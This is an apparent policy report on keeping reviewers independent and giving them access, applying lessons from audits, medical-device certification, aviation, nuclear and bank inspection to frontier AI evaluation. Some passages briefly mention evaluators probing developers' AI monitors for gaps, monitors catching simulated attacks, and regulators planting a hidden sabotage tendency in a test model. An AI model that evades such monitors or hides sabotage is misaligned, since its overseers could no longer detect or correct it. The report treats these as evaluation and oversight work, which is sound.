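Big brands commonly have auditors check working conditions at the factories that make their goods. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 such audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The auditors recorded fewer violations of rules on matters such as child labor, wages and fire exits when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did.

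This study comes closer than the Gujarat experiment to isolating the effect of payment, because the same auditing company did the work whoever paid. Each factory also had at least two audits, so the analysis could control for lasting differences between factories. The brand nearly always decided who would pay, and interviews suggested it didn't base this on the factory's record, but the payer wasn't assigned at random. The researchers had only the auditors' own counts of violations, so they couldn't establish how many each team had missed.

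Auditors also recorded fewer violations when anyone on the team had audited the factory before. The analysis controlled for how many audits each factory had already had, since factories may fix problems between visits. Short and colleagues had expected this result because returning auditors may concentrate on problems they already know about and gradually adopt the managers' point of view.

Teams also recorded more violations when a member had taken more of the company's own courses, which taught skills such as how to spot a manipulated payroll. Graduate degrees made no significant difference, according to *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier summary of the research from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. An AI evaluator with an excellent research record might similarly need to learn how to tell when a company is hiding something.

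### How a client influences a reviewer without asking

A client can get a lenient review by choosing a reviewer who already leans that way, without bribing it or discussing the findings with it. Suppose five evaluators honestly disagree about whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and two of them think it could. Picking one at random would give a 40% chance of a worrying report, but a developer that has read the evaluators' earlier work can hire one of the other three. A contract that gives the evaluator full editorial control wouldn't prevent this, because the evaluator would already be reporting its honest view.

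A reviewer hired by the developer has an incentive to please it to win the next contract. The reviewer may also hope to sell the developer other services, so a harsh report could cost it far more than the review fee. Short and colleagues cite research that finds auditors are laxer when they have lucrative opportunities of this kind and when they face more competition. The finding on competition is a little worrying for AI. More evaluators would be welcome for many reasons, but if developers choose among them, having more also makes it easier to find a lenient one.

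A reviewer can also guess how the client will react and adjust its work to suit. It might skip a test that could embarrass the client, or call a result "inconclusive" when "concerning" would be just as accurate. Because the company hasn't asked for anything, the reviewer has no pressure from the company to disclose, and it may not notice what it is doing. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests can't remain impartial. Their own results are more encouraging, because the same audit firms became much more accurate when the terms of their work changed.

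### What might keep a reviewer honest

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer paid vs investor paid ratings* mentions the usual defense of the rating agencies, which is that their business depends on investors' trust, so no single fee is worth risking it. This works only if somebody who matters to the reviewer wants accuracy and mistakes come to light. Bond investors want accuracy and defaults are hard to hide, yet S&P's ratings rose when issuers began to pay.

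In Gujarat, the firms paying for audits mostly wanted leniency, so a reputation for leniency could bring an auditor business, though Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also suggest that reputation works better in a market with only a few reviewers, but add that in the United States, reporting hasn't been reliably honest without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

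An AI evaluator has a wider audience than a pollution auditor, including governments, journalists and other researchers, many of whom would think less of an evaluator that was lenient with a developer. But an AI evaluator's mistakes may be much harder to detect. If it wrongly describes a 5% risk of catastrophe as negligible, there will probably never be a catastrophe to reveal the error.

Legal liability is another possible restraint. If people who relied on a careless report can sue the reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to look harder, but it can also protect itself by hedging every conclusion.

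Having many clients also helps, because the reviewer depends less on each one. A reviewer with 200 equally large clients loses 0.5% of its income when one leaves, while a reviewer with four loses 25%. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist evaluator working for fees would nearly always be closer to the second case. A large consultancy can more easily afford to lose an evaluation contract, unless, like Accenture, it has other business with the developer. Even a reviewer with many clients may have reason to be lenient. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, but the other plants probably wanted leniency too, so being strict with one could put off the rest.

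### Evaluators that take no fee but need access

METR and Transluce charge OpenAI no fee, but they need unreleased models, internal records and conversations with staff, which only OpenAI can provide. An evaluator that lost this access would have much less to publish and might find it harder to attract donors and good researchers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, much as a consultancy does. The developer can also choose among non-profits as easily as among firms, so it can still pick the one it expects to be lenient.

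Dependence on access may be harder to fix than dependence on fees. If Anthropic stopped paying an evaluator, a foundation or a government could pay instead, but no outside donor can supply Anthropic's unreleased models. The pooled funding that Anthropic favors in the long term wouldn't solve this unless Anthropic also gave up some control over who gets access. A developer can also withdraw access gradually, for example by approving fewer interviews or offering fewer versions of a model next time. It could give a plausible reason for each decision, and the evaluator would struggle to prove that the cuts were retaliation for a critical report.

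The developer needs the evaluator to some extent too. A favorable report from METR helps a company more than one from an unknown group, and people would ask why if a company suddenly stopped working with METR. This probably gives METR more freedom than a new evaluator would have.

Apollo's chief of research publicly criticized OpenAI's access terms while the two sides were still negotiating, so dependence on access doesn't always stop evaluators from criticizing a developer. Publishing a damaging finding about a model may be harder once the evaluator has good access to it, because the evaluator could then lose that access. METR and Redwood did report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, though OpenAI could redact the public version.

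These examples are too few to show how much access affects findings. Comparing paid and unpaid AI evaluators wouldn't show this yet either, because they have examined different things under different terms.

Taking a fee might even improve an evaluator's access. The 2014 bond-rating study only proposed that contracts with issuers improve the flow of private information, but something similar could happen in AI. Anthropic's staff may speak more freely to a contractor than to a non-profit whose reports they can't predict. However, a developer could grant the same access without paying a fee.

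### Could AI copy the Gujarat reforms?

Random assignment of evaluators would be difficult. In its first year, the Gujarat experiment involved 42 audit firms doing a fairly standard job, while AI has only a handful of experienced evaluators with different specialties. An expert in reading a model's internal activity can't easily replace an expert in hacking. But an independent body could choose among the qualified evaluators for each job, and developers could pay a fee they couldn't change, as Gujarat's plants do now.

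Such a body would also have to decide how long an evaluator should stay. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields, where a reviewer needs time to learn the client's business. But the factory audits suggest that familiarity reduces the number of violations a team reports, and that one returning auditor may be enough to have this effect. Replacing an AI evaluation team one person at a time might therefore preserve some of the old team's blind spots.

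Back-checks look easier to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same saved version of the model, if it had the same access. This would work well for measurements, such as how many hacking tasks a model completes, but less well for judgments about whether managers take safety concerns seriously, because two competent reviewers could interview the same people and disagree.

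Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical alternative to back-checks, in which whoever employs a monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A regulator could have a known flaw put into a test model, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage certain kinds of code. An evaluator that didn't report the flaw might lack skill or candor, and the regulator would want to know in either case. However, the developer would probably have to help create the model, and could then tip off an evaluator it wanted to keep.

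## Which rules protect a reviewer's independence, and how have they failed?

Gujarat took the choice of auditor away from the plants. Most legislatures have let the reviewed company keep that choice and tried to protect the reviewer's independence with other rules. Such rules have a long record in three industries: audit firms check the accounts of American listed companies, private certifiers approve medical devices in the EU, and employees of American aircraft makers check their own company's designs for the regulator. Legislators rewrote the rules in all three after a scandal or a disaster.

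### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron, a Texas energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts. Enron had also paid Andersen $27 million for consulting, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the newspaper that "if you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client". He added that nobody yet knew enough to judge whether the fees had influenced Andersen.

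The U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*, 2002) took the hiring of auditors away from managers. A committee of the board now appoints the auditor, sets its pay and settles its disagreements with management about the accounts, so a finance chief can no longer simply replace an auditor who questions the figures. Committee members can't take consulting fees from the company, but they are still directors, and a bad audit report could embarrass them too.

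The act also bars an audit firm from selling certain other services to a company while auditing it, including bookkeeping, valuations, legal advice and the design of financial computer systems. Some of these would leave the firm auditing its own work, and all of them would increase the income it could lose by displeasing the company. The firm can still sell other services, such as tax advice, if the board committee approves them in advance.

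The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it have to step aside after five years, although the firm itself can stay indefinitely. Congress considered making companies change firms as well, but only ordered a study. (The EU does require a change of firm, generally after ten years.)

An auditor who hopes to be hired by a client has a reason to be lenient. The act therefore bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance executive worked on the company's audit for that firm in the year before the new audit begins. This cooling-off rule gives the firm a reason to discourage such moves, because it would lose the client. But the rule covers only the most senior jobs and lasts only a year.

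Audit firms used to review each other. Congress replaced that system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Listed companies fund most of its work through a compulsory fee in proportion to their market value. The fees total $280.3 million for 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). A company can't refuse to pay if it dislikes an inspection. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, has much more influence over the PCAOB than the companies do, because it appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

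### What the PCAOB finds

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 listed clients, and otherwise at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits and examine part of the work on each. The most widely used result is the deficiency rate, the share of those audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives these rates for the six largest firms. The first four are the "Big Four", whose clients make up about 80% of the market value of American listed companies.

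| Audit firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Other audit firms tend to do worse than the Big Four. Inspectors found problems in 39% of all the audits they examined in 2024, and in about half of those by eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports a rate of 66% for audits of brokerage firms in 2025.

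These figures don't show what share of all audits are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones. For example, the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) covers 64 audits, of which inspectors selected 48 for their risk and 12 at random. All three deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk. A deficiency also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't tell, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not its internal books.

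The Deloitte report also lists apparent breaches of the independence rules, including those on advance approval by the client's board committee and on financial and employment relationships. So more than two decades after Sarbanes-Oxley, one of the world's largest audit firms still has trouble following some of the law's basic rules.

It is unclear why the Big Four's deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in a single year. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that better audits explain the whole drop. The earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%, and he puts the odds of one this large occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000. The SEC had meanwhile cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. Kramer also notes that the dates on the four firms' reports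 span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. He suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings.

Kramer admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret. EY, whose rate fell the most, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The combined rate had already fallen from 26% to 20% in reports published before the new members arrived, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. But people outside the PCAOB can't tell how much, which is a serious weakness in a body whose job is to make auditors trustworthy.

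The SEC says it still takes auditing seriously and is setting up its own enforcement group for auditors, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chief Enforcement Accountant Confirms SEC To Staff New Enforcement Group*. But the group will pursue fundamental failures and won't challenge auditors' judgments. It may catch an audit that lacked a required second reviewer, but probably not one in which the auditor was a little too generous to the client.

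### Have inspections improved audits?

The rollout of inspections in the PCAOB's early years gives better evidence than the deficiency rates do. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) looked at how far share prices moved in the three days around a profit announcement. If investors trust a company's figures more, a surprise of the same size should move the share price further.

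After inspections of the large American audit firms began, price reactions at their clients rose by almost 20% relative to those at foreign companies that traded in the United States but had foreign auditors. Inspections of small audit firms started at different times over three years, so the researchers also compared clients of inspected firms with clients of firms not yet inspected, and again found an increase. The effect for large firms was stronger at companies exempt from the act's new audits of internal controls, so those audits are unlikely to explain it.

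This is fairly good evidence that inspections made investors trust audits more, but weaker evidence that the audits got better, because investors could have been wrong. Gipper and colleagues didn't compare the benefits of inspections with their costs. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, though it didn't fund the study.

*Insights into auditor public oversight boards* describes a survey of 170 audit inspectors in 20 countries, 78% of whom said that auditors frequently adjusted their procedures after feedback. 80% agreed that auditors did so to avoid criticism in the inspection report, and 74% that they did so to reduce the risk of enforcement. Inspectors may overstate their own influence, but the paper also checks their answers against a standard measure of how much companies' profits depend on managers' discretionary adjustments. Those adjustments shrank more after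 inspections in countries where inspectors reported that auditors did more testing. Most countries nevertheless forbid inspectors to publish findings about individual audit firms.

Some audit firms try to cheat on inspections. Only 8% of the inspectors said that auditors never "fix" archived files before an inspection, although another 48% called it rare. Only a third said that auditors never improperly obtain confidential information about upcoming inspections. This happened at KPMG, where former PCAOB employees helped the firm learn which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty, partly for this. The Sarbanes-Oxley cooling-off rule applies to auditors who join clients, so it did not cover PCAOB employees who joined an audit firm.

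In 2024 the PCAOB also adopted a rule requiring the largest audit firms to appoint at least one outsider to evaluate their judgments about their own quality controls, but it dropped the requirement in 2026, before it took effect. Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports that firms had complained about costs and a shortage of qualified people. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, also argued that the outsider wouldn't be independent enough, because the audit firm would choose, pay, evaluate and potentially remove them. In his view, a real safeguard would need independent control over those decisions.

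Investor representatives had asked the PCAOB to keep some form of independent challenge. Logothetis has a point, but it applies more widely. The client's board makes much the same decisions about an ordinary auditor, and Anthropic makes them about Accenture. If those decisions are a reason to abolish an audit firm's outside reviewer, they are also a reason to worry about the other two arrangements.

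Logothetis also wants inspectors to concentrate on audit firms' quality-control systems and use individual audits mainly to corroborate their findings, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspection program*. The equivalent in AI would be to check an evaluator's written procedures and repeat fewer of its tests. Reviewing the whole system could catch problems that affect many audits. But Gujarat's audit firms also had safeguards on paper, and repeat measurements exposed their false readings.

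### Breast implants and the certifier that didn't look

In the EU, a manufacturer can't sell most higher-risk medical devices until a notified body has certified them. Notified bodies are organizations, mostly private companies, that national governments have authorized to do this work. The manufacturer picks one from anywhere in the EU and pays it.

The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to make breast implants with medical-grade silicone. PIP secretly filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had an implant inspected. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the visits.

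French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the fraud or went easy on PIP to keep its business. It worked on the assumption that the manufacturer was basically honest. The client-pays model may still have mattered, because a certifier that does more than the rules demand has higher costs and can lose clients to one that doesn't. Checking PIP's purchase records might have shown that it bought too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made. An AI auditor could similarly compare a developer's computing records with the list of models it has disclosed.

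Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required of a notified body. In February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules, but a certifier that carries out few checks is unlikely to find such evidence.

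The Court of Justice accepted that the law on notified bodies was meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany later that year. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in its work on PIP. Patients' chances of compensation therefore depended heavily on where they sued.

By the time of the Schmitt ruling, the European Commission had already tightened its supervision of notified bodies and recommended unannounced visits. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which began to apply in May 2021, made much stronger rules binding:

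- Experts from the Commission and other member states help to assess any organization that wants to become a notified body, so one lenient government can't easily approve it alone.
- Notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year and make at least one unannounced visit every five years, when they must also test samples of the devices.
- A lead auditor should generally spend no more than three consecutive years on the same manufacturer.
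- A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must tell a new one about any earlier refusal.

Because of the last rule, a notified body at least knows when an applicant may be looking for a more lenient reviewer. But the manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body, and one surprise visit in five years is not many. No experiment like the one in Gujarat has tested these reforms, so it is hard to say how many frauds they would catch.

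### Boeing's employees as the regulator's reviewers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own staff. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 employees did this work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid them and managed their careers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA delegates this work largely because it can't employ enough specialists itself, and governments that want to review frontier AI have the same problem.

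Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had considered the result catastrophic. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency, and apparently no rule clearly required them to.

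Boeing also admitted, in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. The group didn't know that Boeing had expanded MCAS to operate at much lower speeds, although other Boeing employees had told FAA staff working on a different part of the certification. As a result, the FAA's report on pilot training and the pilots' manuals left out MCAS.

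The committee cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding Boeing employees who represented the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, so replacing company employees with officials would not have solved everything.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Under the act, the FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects to represent the FAA. Managers who interfere with these employees' work can face civil penalties, and the employees may contact the FAA directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The act also extended whistleblower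 protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

An expert panel set up under the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized the management of the FAA's representatives, reducing the opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, Boeing could still retaliate through the representatives' salaries and furlough ranking.

### Which safeguards could a contract provide?

A developer and an evaluator could adopt several of these rules without a law. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions already include limits on side business and some protection from retaliation. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, cooling-off periods in both directions, and a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors.

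| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Strength of the evidence | Contract or statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Selection** by someone other than the company's managers | Managers can pick a lenient reviewer or replace a strict one | Fairly strong for assignment by an outside body, from Gujarat, although other changes came with it; weaker for a board committee | A contract can give the choice to an outside body; only a statute can stop a developer from avoiding that body |
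| **Payment** that the company can't vary or withhold | A reviewer fears losing its fee | Moderate, from bond ratings and factory audits | A contract can fix the fee or use a pooled fund; a compulsory levy needs a statute |
| Limits on **side business** | Andersen's consulting income from Enron | Suggestive; the conflict is clear, but its effect on Andersen isn't | Contract |
| **Rotation** of reviewers | A reviewer gets used to the client's point of view | Moderate that new auditors find more, from factory audits; weak for a five-year limit on partners | Contract |
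| **Cooling-off** before changing sides | Reviewers hope for jobs at a client; inspectors take secrets to an audit firm | Weak; KPMG shows the danger, but not that a waiting period would prevent it | Probably a statute, especially in California |
| **Oversight** of the reviewer | Poor work goes unnoticed, as at PIP | Fairly strong, from back-checks in Gujarat and the PCAOB's rollout | A contract can arrange repeat tests; inspecting and banning reviewers across the industry needs a statute |
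| **Liability** for careless work | Patients harmed by PIP implants struggled to get compensation | Weak; Andersen could already be sued before Enron collapsed | Mostly a statute, because the people at risk aren't parties to the contract |
| **Protection from retaliation** | Pressure on the FAA's representatives at Boeing | Weak; the expert panel found improvement, but Boeing could still retaliate | A contract can guarantee a minimum term and rule out some lawsuits; whistleblower rights and penalties need a statute |

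A contract can't easily impose a cooling-off period on reviewers, because California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that stop people from taking another job. An evaluator could still promise to remove from the review anyone who applies for a job with the developer, much as California's AB 1405 will require for covered audits.

Outside selection and oversight of the reviewer are the two safeguards with the best evidence, and the two that contracts secure least reliably. OpenAI could agree to let an independent body choose its evaluators and have a second team repeat some of their tests. But it could let the agreement lapse after a critical report, and a rival that never signed one would face no such check.

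Independence alone wouldn't have been enough at Boeing. The FAA officials who set training requirements didn't work for the company, but they couldn't account for a change to MCAS that Boeing's pilots had hidden from them.

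## How do reviewers get access, and what happens when it is refused?

The FAA could legally demand documents from Boeing, but its training group didn't know that it needed to ask about the expanded MCAS. Reviewers of AI may also not know what to ask for, and most of them lack the legal power to demand it. A reviewer has access by right if a law obliges the company to provide it, as company auditors and government inspectors do, and access by contract if the company has promised it. Apart from what the European Commission can demand, reviewers of frontier AI have so far had access only by agreement.

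### A company auditor's right to records and answers

Under section 499 of Britain's Companies Act 2006, an auditor can see a company's books, accounts and vouchers at any time, and can demand any information or explanations the auditor thinks necessary. In Illinois, an AI auditor will have a right only to what is "reasonably necessary", and the developer can dispute what that means.

The British duty to answer covers the company, its officers and employees, its British subsidiaries and their staff, and anyone else who holds the company's accounting records. People who held one of these roles at the relevant time must answer too, so an employee can't avoid questions by resigning. If a subsidiary is abroad, the parent company must take all reasonable steps to get the information from it. A similar duty in AI could cover a cloud provider that stores a developer's logs, or a safety researcher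 whom the developer has dismissed.

People questioned under the act can withhold legally privileged communications, such as a lawyer's advice. Prosecutors can't use their answers against them, except to prosecute them for misleading the auditor or failing to answer.

Under section 501, anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives an auditor materially misleading information can go to prison for up to two years. Failing to answer without delay is also an offense, but the maximum fine is £1,000, which a large company would hardly notice. The company probably has more to fear from what the auditor will write. The auditor can also ask a court to order the person to comply.

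### When an auditor can't see enough

British auditors who don't get all the information they need must say so in their report. Auditing standards then determine what kind of opinion they give. Suppose a retailer won't let its auditor count the stock in one warehouse. If the missing evidence could hide a significant error, but one that affects only that part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which says the accounts are sound except for the possible effects of what the auditor couldn't check. If the possible error could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims an opinion, meaning it declines to give one.

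If managers impose such a limit partway through an audit, the auditor is likely to ask them to lift it, then raise it with the board, and perhaps resign. Lenders often insist on clean audited accounts, and in the United States, the SEC generally doesn't accept a listed company's yearly accounts if the auditor's opinion is limited in this way. Auditors can therefore often get the evidence without going to court.

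An AI evaluator can also decline to give an opinion. Apollo's terms let it report that it couldn't assess one of OpenAI's claims, but OpenAI could still release its models, because nobody requires OpenAI to get a clean opinion from Apollo. A disclaimed opinion would matter as much in AI only if something a developer wants depended on a clean one. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI they buy, which would give developers a commercial reason to provide the evidence.

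Auditors normally keep what they learn confidential, but section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act makes an exception for certain illegal acts. The procedure gives the company several chances to act first:

- An auditor who finds a likely illegal act must make sure that the board's audit committee knows about it, unless it is clearly trivial.
- If the act has a material effect on the accounts, managers don't deal with it, and the auditor expects to resign or change its opinion as a result, it must report to the full board.
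- The board then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
- If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the auditor must give the SEC its own report by the end of the next business day, even if it resigns.

Private parties can't sue the auditor over what it says in that report. AI evaluators would need a somewhat different rule, because a developer can take a dangerous risk without breaking any law. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators eventually take especially serious concerns to a government body if the developer's own oversight has failed to address them.

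### Inspectors who work at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978. In December 2022 it had about 150 of these resident inspectors, including some at fuel facilities and construction sites.

A federal regulation, 10 C.F.R. 50.70, reproduced by FindLaw, gives nuclear plant inspectors their access. Plant owners must open their records, premises and activities to inspection. On request, they must also provide a rent-free office where plant staff can't watch or overhear the inspectors. The suggested size is 250 square feet. Inspectors get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they identify themselves and comply with the plant's security and safety rules. Staff at power reactors may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

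The regulation sounds like Sam Altman's "employee-like access", but it also settles practical details that weaken access when a company controls them. METR and Redwood worked under escort at OpenAI, and Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI authorizes. A resident inspector can visit the control room, read the operators' logbook or watch a repair. Inspectors also ask employees about safety concerns, and employees can bring allegations to them.

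The timing of visits can be hard to predict. Under NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), inspectors at certain fuel facilities are to spend at least 50 hours a year on site late at night, at weekends or on holidays, without following a regular pattern.

Inspectors who spend years at one plant may come to see things as its managers do, which is a form of regulatory capture. The NRC discourages inspectors from attending social events with plant employees and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* requires them to spend at least a week a year inspecting another site. Their managers should watch them at work once a year, and must record in the inspectors' performance reviews whether they are objective. The NRC also counts hostility toward a plant as a failure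 of objectivity. NRC managers ask plants for feedback on inspections, which could expose an unfair inspector but also lets a plant complain about a strict one.

In 2022 the NRC allowed inspectors to stay at one plant for no more than seven years. In June 2026 it raised the limit at the fuel facilities from seven years to ten.

A legal right of access doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of inspection. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, changes approved in March 2026, together with earlier and proposed ones, cut the hours of routine inspection at nuclear plants by 38%. The NRC says plants have become safer and some inspections found very little. It kept two resident inspectors at each plant, but will do some other inspections remotely. The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) still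 calls on-site inspection the most effective method.

Inspectors can also miss a serious problem in a plant they visit every day. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident inspectors had worked there for years. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about the lid's condition.

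### Examiners inside banks

Under 12 U.S.C. 481, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The statute is less detailed than the nuclear regulation about office space and surprise visits. Examiners can arrive unannounced, but they normally tell the bank in advance which records they want.

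Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* describes how dedicated teams of supervisors continuously monitor the largest banks. In 2012, about 110 examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York worked inside JPMorgan Chase. That year the bank lost $6.2 billion on trades run from London. A Senate subcommittee later found that JPMorgan had left data on the trades out of its routine reports to the OCC, and that the OCC had been slow to follow up when reports were missing. Examiners had the power to demand the data, but JPMorgan still largely controlled what they received unless they made a specific request.

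The OCC has generally moved the examiner in charge of a large bank after about five years to limit capture. A senior examiner who leaves the government generally must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

Bank examination reports are confidential, and a bank can't publish its own without permission. This lets a bank discuss a weakness with its supervisors without starting a run on its deposits, but outsiders have a hard time judging the supervisors' work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, publishes most of its plant inspection reports. AI evaluators may need some of the same secrecy as bank supervisors, for example when they find a way past a developer's monitor, but that reason for secrecy ends once the developer fixes the problem.

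Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023. Supervisors had access, but didn't make the bank fix the problems they found in time. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, thinks such failures may recur even under officials who believe in strong supervision. One reason he gives is that agencies try to standardize supervisors' work, which can discourage them from using the judgment the job requires. An AI regulator that gave its inspectors a long checklist could make the same mistake.

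### Matching access to the confidence sought

How much access an AI reviewer needs depends on what it wants to conclude. Brundage and colleagues say access should be proportional to an audit's scope and to the confidence sought, and they use four AI Assurance Levels to describe that confidence. The last column of the table gives examples of the access each level would probably need.

| Level | What a favorable result would mean | Access likely to be necessary |
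|---|---|---|
| 1: time-limited review of one system | Reviewers found no evidence of a specified danger in the time they had | A version of the model to test, and the company's own results and explanations |
| 2: wider review over several months | The company's main claims held up when auditors checked a sample of them | Raw test data and transcripts, some model internals, decision records, and interviews |
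| 3: oversight lasting years | Auditors could follow a concern into any part of the company and found no serious unresolved problem | Training systems, records of how the company uses its computing power, and staff whom the auditors choose |
| 4: continuous verification | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Evidence that the company can't easily fake, such as independent measurements of its computing hardware |

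Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a baseline for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. Suppose a developer says its monitor caught 95% of simulated attacks. A reviewer at the first level might quote the figure and note who supplied it. At the second level, the reviewer would ask for the transcripts and check a sample, including some from attacks the developer left out of its calculation.

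Deep access doesn't by itself put a review at a high level, because it may cover only one training run.

### Infrastructure, staff and documents

Charnock and colleagues, several of them at the research institute GovAI, divide access into three kinds. Infrastructure access lets evaluators use the developer's monitoring systems, training environments, internal models and sandboxes, which are restricted environments for testing AI agents. Personnel access includes interviews, demonstrations, meetings and messaging channels. Documentation access covers material such as agent logs, incident reports and internal test results.

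A reviewer learns more from documents, tests and staff interviews together because each can expose errors in the others. For example, a reviewer might read in a policy document that a monitor covers every internal agent. The reviewer then tries to evade the monitor and finds that it misses agents started from one older tool. In an interview, an engineer explains that the whole team knows about the gap but hasn't had time to close it. The test alone would not have revealed that staff already knew.

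According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the agents had written and done, but they couldn't test their explanation of the model's behavior by putting the same model in a similar situation.

Agreeing on access before an incident would let evaluators learn the developer's systems in advance and start sooner. Charnock and colleagues recommend much the same access as the AI Evaluator Forum does. Evaluators would get the access given to employees who do similar risk assessments or to senior alignment researchers.

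### What developers fear, and how other sectors respond

Developers have good reason to worry that evaluators could leak trade secrets to rivals. Banks and nuclear plants have some protection because their inspectors are federal employees, who can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year for disclosing trade secrets. A private evaluator would mostly face a lawsuit, although deliberate theft of trade secrets can be a crime for anyone.

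Companies also share secrets with prospective buyers, who are sometimes competitors. In such deals, a small group, often outside lawyers and consultants, may read the sensitive files and pass on only its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, in which only part of the audit team sees certain material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. But the rest of the team then can't check their colleagues' work.

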